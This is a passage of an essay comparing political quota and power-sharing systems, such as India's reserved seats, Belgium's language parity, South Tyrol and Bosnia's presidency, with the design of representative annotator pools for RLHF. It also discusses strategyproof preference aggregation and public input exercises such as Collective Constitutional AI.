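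In 2008, India redrew its electoral map and removed the quota from some seats that had been reserved for Scheduled Caste candidates for more than 30 years. In a district where every seat had been reserved, the estimated share of Scheduled Caste winners afterwards would be only 2.3 percentage points higher than in a district where none had been. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.4 to 6.0, so the true effect could be zero. An earlier study of quotas for women in Mumbai found a lasting gain of 17.9 points.

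Few of the Scheduled Caste legislators ran again once their seats were open to everyone. Newspapers reported that some were disappointed when their parties did not nominate them, and independents won only 3% of seats in the period. Parties could still nominate Scheduled Caste candidates in the seats that remained reserved, so they might treat these politicians differently if India abolished all the quotas at once.

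Other benefits may last longer. *Reservation to Transformation* reports that village quotas improved roads and electricity supply and helped members of the Scheduled Castes enter higher-status occupations. These gains remained after villages lost their reserved status. This is compatible with Bhavnani's result, because a road remains after the politician who asked for it leaves office.

### Equal ministers in Belgium and fixed seats in Brussels

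Belgium's main quota is based on language and divides cabinet posts equally between French and Dutch speakers. Dutch speakers are about 60% of the population and French speakers about 40%, so French speakers have one and a half times as many ministers per person as Dutch speakers. Since 1970, this rule has prevented the larger group from governing alone.

One drawback is weaker accountability. Almost every Belgian party competes in only one of the two languages, so a voter in Ghent cannot vote against a French-speaking minister who makes decisions for the whole country. The rule also guarantees nothing to Belgium's third official language group, the roughly 80,000 German speakers in the east, and can leave them with almost no say. As Szabó explains, their parliament chooses one of the 60 senators, but elected members of the federal parliament sit in either a French or a Dutch language group.

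Brussels protects its Dutch-speaking minority. Since 2004, its regional parliament has had 17 seats for Dutch speakers and 72 for French speakers. In 2009, Dutch-language parties won about 11% of the vote and received 19% of the seats, so each of their seats took about half as many votes as a French-language seat. A regional government also needs majority support in both language groups. This secures Dutch speakers a place in governing the city, but it can make governments very hard to form. After the June 2024 election, the parties took longer to form one than the 541 days Belgium's national parties needed in 2010 and 2011. A major obstacle was the French-speaking Socialists' refusal to govern with the Flemish nationalists, whom the Dutch-speaking parties wanted to include.

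Brussels voters do not have to register as French or Dutch speakers. They choose a French- or Dutch-language list when they vote, so French speakers can help decide who fills the 17 Dutch-speaking seats. In 2024 a new party led by Fouad Ahidar won three of those seats, probably with many votes from people who mainly speak French. Letting voters choose avoids labelling them, but it weakens the link between the seats and the community they are meant to protect. Something similar could happen in an annotator pool if bilingual people joined whichever quota had more vacancies or better pay.

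Migrants are a larger omission. More than a third of the people living in Brussels are not Belgian citizens and cannot vote in regional elections, and many speak neither French nor Dutch at home. A developer that sets language quotas country by country could similarly recruit German speakers in Germany and Turkish speakers in Turkey but miss Turkish speakers in Berlin, whose preferences may differ from those of both groups.

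### South Tyrol's job quotas

South Tyrol, which Italy annexed after the First World War, extends proportionality to ordinary public jobs. Under Fascism, the Italian state had suppressed German in schools and offices, and in the early 1970s Italian speakers still held most state posts in the province. The autonomy statute of 1972 introduced quotas based on each language group's size, and over the next three decades German speakers' share of the posts rose towards their share of the population. German speakers are now about 69% of those who declare a group, Italian speakers 27%, and speakers of Ladin, a small Romance language, 4%. Candidates must also pass a language test, which makes it easier for residents to deal with officials in their own language.

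The quotas sometimes left jobs vacant because too few qualified people applied from the group the jobs were reserved for. They also meant turning away a stronger candidate from another group. These drawbacks are easier to defend while the quotas are correcting an earlier exclusion than once each group has roughly its share.

To apply for a job under the quota, a person has to declare membership of one of the three groups. Nobody checks whether the declaration matches the language the person speaks at home. Someone who belongs to none of the groups can say so, but must still attach themselves to one to use the quota. Alexander Langer, a Green politician who campaigned against dividing people in this way, refused to make a declaration, so in 1995 the authorities barred him from running for mayor of Bolzano, the provincial capital.

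An annotator pool has an equivalent problem when its sign-up form allows only one first language. Someone who grew up speaking both Welsh and English has to leave one out, and the developer then treats their judgments as evidence about only one community. The form could instead accept several languages, and the developer could divide the person's weight between them. Counting a bilingual person as half a Welsh speaker and half an English speaker keeps their total influence equal to everyone else's. This would not settle which community they feel they belong to, but a single answer matters less for an annotator pool than for an office with one vacancy.

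South Tyrol keeps individual declarations of language group private. They stay in sealed envelopes at a court, and an applicant produces a certificate only when a job or candidacy requires it. A developer who asks annotators about their language and ethnicity would need a similar safeguard, especially where a government persecutes one of the groups.

### When the count itself becomes a dispute

Proportional quotas need an agreed count of each group, and that count usually becomes political when it decides how much power a group gets. Belgium's census used to ask people which languages they spoke, and the results could change a municipality's official language. Flemish politicians complained that people who spoke a Flemish dialect at home were reporting French because of its prestige. The 1947 census showed French spreading around Brussels, and the government delayed publishing the language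 results until 1954. Three municipalities then became part of the officially bilingual area.

Many Flemish mayors refused to cooperate with another language count. Parliament removed the language questions from the census in 1961 and soon afterwards fixed the border between the language areas by law. Belgium has had no official count of its language groups since. Equal numbers of ministers and fixed seats in Brussels don't require a count, which is a practical advantage over proportional shares, but nobody can use official figures to show that the shares have become unfair.

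Dialect speakers pose the same problem for anyone allocating annotators from census data. In India's 2011 census, some 51 million people named Bhojpuri as their language and were counted as Hindi speakers, though many linguists consider Bhojpuri a separate language. A developer who relied on the Hindi total could fill every Hindi place without recruiting any Bhojpuri speakers. Recording the name people give their own language, and grouping the answers later, would at least make the omission visible.

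Lebanon still divides parliamentary seats by religion, but it has not held an official census since 1932. That census included many emigrants, who were disproportionately Christian, and gave Christians a slight majority. From independence in 1943, Christians received six seats for every five that went to Muslims and Druze. An agreement reached in 1989, near the end of the civil war, changed the ratio to one to one. Most estimates now put Christians well below half the population, but no government has held a new census because it could reopen the whole power-sharing settlement.

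The treatment of emigrants matters for annotator pools too. An online platform might find it much easier to recruit Tamil speakers in London or Toronto than in rural Tamil Nadu. The emigrants speak the language well and may use the chatbot, but they could answer the question about ageing parents differently from people in India. A quota based only on first language would not distinguish between the two groups. Population shares also go out of date, so a developer who uses them has to decide in advance when to update them. Otherwise, each update becomes a negotiation in which some communities expect to lose.

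### People outside the named groups

Like every list of groups, India's leaves some people out. In 1950, the country abolished reserved seats for Muslims and Christians but kept them for castes and tribes. Members of the listed castes who convert to Islam or Christianity still lose their Scheduled Caste status. Until 1976, some people counted as members of a Scheduled Caste in one part of a state but not in another. The categories are also so broad that a particular caste or tribe may never hold a reserved seat. Pande notes that they covered roughly 779 castes and 250 tribes.

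Bosnia has a stricter rule, because nobody outside its three named peoples can serve in the presidency or the House of Peoples. The three peoples speak mutually intelligible languages and differ mainly in religion and history. In the 2013 census, nearly 4% of people did not identify with any of the three, a slightly larger share than D makes up of the hypothetical country.

Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, went to the European Court of Human Rights to challenge the rules that barred them from standing for election. In December 2009, the court ruled that the ban was unlawful discrimination. It accepted that the rules had helped to end a war, but found that this no longer justified a complete ban.

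Later cases showed that the rules excluded more people than the two men's case suggested. Azra Zornić, who described herself simply as a citizen of Bosnia and refused to declare an ethnic group, won her case in 2014. Ilijaz Pilav, a Bosniak, could not run for the presidency because he lived in Republika Srpska, which elects only the Serb member. He won his case in 2016. Svetozar Pudarić, a Serb, could not run because he lived in the Federation, which elects only the Bosniak and Croat members. He won in 2020. By the census figures, the residence rules shut more people out of the presidency than the ban on those outside the three peoples.

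Slaven Kovačević, who lives in Sarajevo, complained as a voter that the combination of ethnic and residence rules prevented him from voting for the candidates he thought best. A chamber of the court agreed in 2023, in a judgment that threatened the whole system of ethnic representation. In June 2025 the court's Grand Chamber reversed the outcome and declared the complaint inadmissible, finding that Kovačević did not qualify as a victim of the rules. The judgments in the earlier cases still stand, but more than 15 years after the first, Bosnia had not changed its constitution to comply with any of them. Amending it requires the agreement of politicians who hold office under the existing quotas.

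When a developer recruits annotators, speakers of languages missing from its list are in the same position as Sejdić and Finci. They may use the model every day, but if the sign-up form has a fixed menu of languages, they either can't sign up or are recorded as speakers of another language. A developer that recruits Tamil speakers only in Tamil Nadu would miss a Tamil speaker in Delhi, whose position is like Pilav's.

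An "other" category is a partial remedy. The upper house of Bosnia's Federation reserves 11 of its 80 seats for people outside the three main groups. But Roma, Jews and people who refuse to declare a group may have little in common beyond being outside those groups. If a developer reserved 60 of 2,000 annotator places for "other languages" and 30 languages shared them equally, each would have two annotators. Two people could warn the developer about a slur but would be too few to show what most speakers of their language prefer.

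## What carries over from parliaments to annotator pools

Annotators and legislators both stand in for a larger group, but they do it in very different ways.

| | Legislator | Annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the place through | Election or a party list | Recruitment, often by a contractor |
| Answers to | Voters and a party | The contractor |
| Decides by | Negotiating over many issues at once | Judging one set of responses, usually alone |
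| Can protest by | Speaking, boycotting, bringing down a government | Quitting, after which someone else takes the place |

Qiu compares preference data to both legislatures and juries. The jury is the closer match, because jurors and annotators are both ordinary people whom nobody elected. But jurors, unlike annotators, discuss the case with one another, and their verdict binds the court.

### Which political findings still apply

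Lijphart's model relies on leaders who can strike a compromise and persuade their followers to accept it. A legislator from D could back A's tax bill in return for help with D's schools. An annotator from D has nothing to trade, so Belgium's experience with equal numbers of ministers is weak evidence for equal numbers of annotators.

India's quotas worked best where holders of reserved posts controlled something valuable. Tribal council leaders could steer paid work to their own group, but annotators have no jobs or budgets to hand out, so this benefit doesn't carry over. The evidence that guarantees for named groups reduce conflict doesn't carry over either, since few communities would resort to violence over a chatbot. Communities might still resent getting less than a neighbouring community if they know how the developer treats each one.

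The problems caused by the rules carry over much more easily. A fixed list leaves out whoever isn't on it, whether it governs a presidency or a sign-up form. Equal shares reward a community for splitting, though in an annotator pool the lobbying would come from community organisations and contractors, since a single annotator gains little from it. Any rule that can end in deadlock favours whoever likes the default. This may be worse for a language model, because its default comes from earlier training and people may not know what it is until they test it, whereas a parliament's default is usually a law that members can read.

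Pande's theoretical result about quotas also applies, because extra annotators from D gain it little if the majority still decides everything by itself.

### Data point or delegate?

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three jobs that developers give annotators, often without saying which they mean. Annotators can *extend* the developer's own judgment to cases it has no time to decide. They can provide *evidence* about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have *authority*, as a "mini-legislature" whose decisions the developer has reason to follow even when it disagrees.

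OpenAI used InstructGPT's annotators mainly for the first job. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when choosing annotators. A quota for D would achieve little under that rule because it would tend to admit people from D who already agreed with OpenAI. Anthropic's early annotators were closer to witnesses, because the company let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not screen them for agreement.

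Coyne argues that a lone annotator has no authority, but that a group can have some if it is a random or representative sample and the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. Coyne also warns that a developer could advertise a representative pool but keep overruling it, and so appear to share the blame for decisions the developer still controls.

The political scientist Jane Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, asked when a disadvantaged group benefits from *descriptive representation*, meaning representatives who share its background and experiences. Mansbridge named four situations:

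- The group distrusts those who usually speak for it.
- Its interests on an issue are "uncrystallized", so parties and candidates have not yet taken positions.
- Society has treated its members as unfit to govern.
- Its members doubt that the government is legitimate.

Descriptive representation helps in the last two situations largely because people can see members of their group in power. Anonymous annotators can't provide that.

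Uncrystallized interests carry over better. In 1993 Carol Moseley-Braun, then the only Black US senator, noticed that an amendment would renew a patent on a design featuring the Confederate flag. Nobody had campaigned on the issue, and without her the amendment would have passed unnoticed. She persuaded enough senators to change their votes that it was defeated. The slur in the joke is a similar problem, because a developer who has never heard the word wouldn't know to ask about it. But an annotator who can only pick the other punchline adds one vote for it and can't persuade anyone. If annotators could flag a response and explain why, they could do part of what Moseley-Braun did.

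Mansbridge thinks shared background matters less when an assembly only counts votes. A right-handed legislator who would lose the next election by ignoring left-handers will vote for their interests. Annotators face no election, so an annotator from one linguistic community has no comparable reason to work out what another community wants. Shared background therefore matters more when counting annotators' preferences than when counting legislators' votes.

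The number of representatives a group needs also depends on whether the assembly is discussing or counting votes. In theory, one person can bring a group's perspective into a discussion, but in practice a group needs several to show its internal disagreements and be taken seriously. When interests conflict and the assembly has to vote, Mansbridge wants each group to have votes in proportion to its size. This supports recruiting enough people from D to learn what they think, then weighting their judgments by population. Mansbridge also prefers flexible arrangements to permanent quotas, which treat any member of a group as able to speak for all of it. Flexibility is far easier for a developer, who can revise quotas with every new dataset, than for a country that has to amend its constitution.

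An annotator may also have no settled view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an answer on the spot. Removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Such filtering is risky for small communities. If a poor translation confuses D's annotators, they will look inconsistent, and the developer might remove the people it most needed to hear from.

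### When misreporting pays

An annotator who knows how the developer combines judgments can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying about their ranking. In the earlier example with three answers about ageing parents, the compromise beat duty by 1.3 to 1.2 under a Borda count. Duty's supporters honestly rank the compromise second, but if some of them, making up slightly more than 10% of all annotators, rank it last instead, duty wins. The compromise's supporters can retaliate by ranking duty last.

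| Answer | Score if everyone is honest | Score if both camps lie |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 1.30 | 0.85 |
| Duty | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| Own wishes | 0.50 | 1.25 |

When everyone in both camps lies about their preferences, the answer that follows the user's own wishes wins, although 75% of people like it least. Standard reward training has the same weakness because it approximates a Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* therefore treats data collection as an incentive design problem. Lying cannot help an annotator if there are only two responses and the developer simply counts votes.

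A method is *strategyproof* if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing methods, including MaxMin-RLHF, are not strategyproof. One of their examples has two annotators and two features of an answer, say warmth and detail. The first annotator cares only about warmth and the second only about detail. Answer P scores 0.5 on both features, while Q scores 0.75 on warmth and zero on detail. If both annotators are honest, P wins with a total of 1 against 0.75. If the first annotator pretends to dislike detail as much as they like warmth, P's total falls to 0.5 and Q wins. The first annotator's satisfaction then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to zero.

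With *k* annotators, a strategyproof method, which removes any incentive to misreport preferences, can guarantee no more than 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction. For example, suppose 100 annotators each have a favourite answer that everyone else finds useless, and all of them would be almost as happy with one compromise. Random dictatorship, a strategyproof method that follows one randomly chosen annotator, would satisfy only that person, while the compromise would almost fully satisfy all of them.

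Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that leaves annotators only a small incentive to lie. It estimates how much each annotator values each feature, then takes the median across annotators instead of the average. If five annotators value family duty at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the median is 0.5 and the average is 0.48. If the last annotator claims a value of 5 instead, the average rises to 1.3 but the median stays at 0.5. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method trains the model for the worst case within the range of plausible values.

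With suitable data, quadrupling the number of judgments an annotator makes roughly halves the upper limit on what that person can gain by lying. The method's error comes from the gap between the median and the average, which shrinks as the pool grows, and from estimation error, whose bound grows in proportion to the number of annotators. If the pool doubled, each person would have to make about four times as many judgments to keep the bound on estimation error steady.

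The proof also assumes that a model can adjust every feature independently. That is doubtful for the question about ageing parents, since an answer can't put both family duty and the user's own wishes first. A median also doesn't reflect how extreme a rating is, whether the rating is sincere or exaggerated, so D's horror at a slur would count no more than mild dislike.

One annotator among 2,000 has little reason to study the rule. A contractor who supplies all 500 people from D has more reason to, and could invent judgments to save money or coach annotators to favour a government's views. A community organisation that controls its own data could do the same to strengthen its bargaining position. Kim and colleagues' bound on manipulation is more relevant here because it limits how much a whole group can gain.

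Quality checks are of limited help. *Users as Annotators* (2025) lists contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers as the usual controls on professional annotators, and notes that these are impractical for anonymous users. Even with professionals, a question about family duty has no known answer to test against. A developer could instead divide D's places between two independent contractors and investigate if their results differ sharply.

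### Asking the public to write the rules

Some developers have tried to give the public a more active role. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 US adults to propose rules for a chatbot. The sample was roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants contributed 1,127 statements through Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. The team kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant or offensive proposals.

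The software inferred two opinion groups from the votes. The team then scored each statement *s* by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement:

$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

A statement with 90% support in both groups scores 0.81. One with 99% support in the first and 60% in the second scores 0.59, below the effective cut-off of 0.723. This formula lets the smaller group block a statement that most participants like, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. A community of D's size would still be unprotected, because about 30 people in a sample of 1,000 are unlikely to form one of two groups.

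If the four communities were listed separately, a rule with 90% support in each would score only 0.66 and fail. Preferring X would score 0.15 and preferring Y 0.006, both far too low to pass. Splitting a community would also count its opinion twice.

The team turned the successful statements into a constitution of 75 principles, which Anthropic (2023) published. About half its concepts overlapped with the company's own constitution, and it placed more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Huang and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one on each constitution. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. Although a representative sample had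 written that constitution, the model's answers to opinion-survey questions were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

The exercise in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) was more international but gave participants less control over the agenda. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of at least five prompts that the company had selected. About a third lived in the United States. Everyone had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying OpenAI's Model Spec, its written rules for model behaviour. Disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

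An average can hide a small community's disagreement here too. If community D made up 3% of participants and agreed only 10% of the time, 82% agreement among everyone else would still produce an average of about 80%. Staff and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some and rejected or postponed others. The company did not check the final proposals with participants, and it reported changes to the document without testing their effect on a model.

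Both exercises let people explain or propose something, which ordinary annotation rarely does, but neither let them negotiate with one another or reject the result. Chalkidis found that developers seldom make clear who chose a model's objectives or which objective takes priority when two conflict. Company staff wrote Anthropic's newer constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), with contributions from Claude models and feedback from outside reviewers. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects that such a thorough document settles questions that should stay open to public debate. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Its members could discuss and bargain, but their decisions would bind developers only if the developers agreed or a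 law required it.

### A mixed arrangement for the four communities

Coyne recommends separate training pipelines for different kinds of questions because no single role for annotators suits every kind. In the hypothetical country, a developer could follow this advice by recruiting 500 people from each community, weighting their judgments by population for shared defaults, and letting communities object to responses that harm them in particular.

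For the question about ageing parents, the population-weighted count gives X 49.3%, so Y wins narrowly. But the margin of error is about 2.8 points. If 49.3% were the true share, a sample like this would wrongly put X ahead about 31% of the time, and a proportional sample of 2,000 would do so about 26% of the time. It is therefore sensible to treat the result as a tie. The chatbot could discuss both family duty and the user's wishes, or ask which matters more to them. If it had to choose one, it would choose Y. The 500 judgments from D would also help it write a good version of X for anyone who asks.

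D might object to Y, since 90% of its members prefer X. Suppose an objection succeeds only if two thirds of a community's annotators find a response unacceptable, the harm falls mainly on that community, and a reasonable alternative exists. Reviewers would reject D's objection to Y, because preferring X isn't the same as finding Y unacceptable, and any harm wouldn't fall mainly on D, since people in every community have ageing parents. But if 95% of D's annotators called the joke with the slur unacceptable, reviewers would uphold that objection, even though the slur won 67.9% of the population-weighted vote. The chatbot would then use the other punchline, and everyone else would get a slightly weaker joke.

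The arrangement protects permanent minorities on shared policies only if they can show a specific harm. A very small language community also may not have 500 people to recruit.

Objections could also spread to more and more subjects, as petitions of concern did in Northern Ireland. A could claim that individual freedom is central to its culture and call X an attack on it. Reviewers would have to reject weak claims, which they could not do credibly if they worked for the developer. If the disputed response stays in use during a review, the developer gains from delay. If the developer withdraws it at once, a community can temporarily block any response by objecting. A 30-day limit like Belgium's would reduce both problems but not remove them.

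Speakers of unlisted languages also need a way to take part. The developer could accept an objection from any 50 people who describe a shared harm, then recruit more speakers of their language to check it. A community would gain little by splitting into smaller groups, because the population weights would stay the same and reviewers would judge each objection on its merits. But organised groups would have a strong incentive to exaggerate, and using a median does not protect against exaggeration when the question is whether a response is unacceptable.

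The hardest cases arise when two communities each have a specific claim to the same subject. In the earlier example of the land that A's government took from D's speakers, D could object to an account that leaves out the expulsion, and A could object to one that includes it. Both objections would meet the test. Historical evidence might settle what happened, but people could still disagree about whose fault it was and what A owes D now. Falling back on population weights would let A decide.
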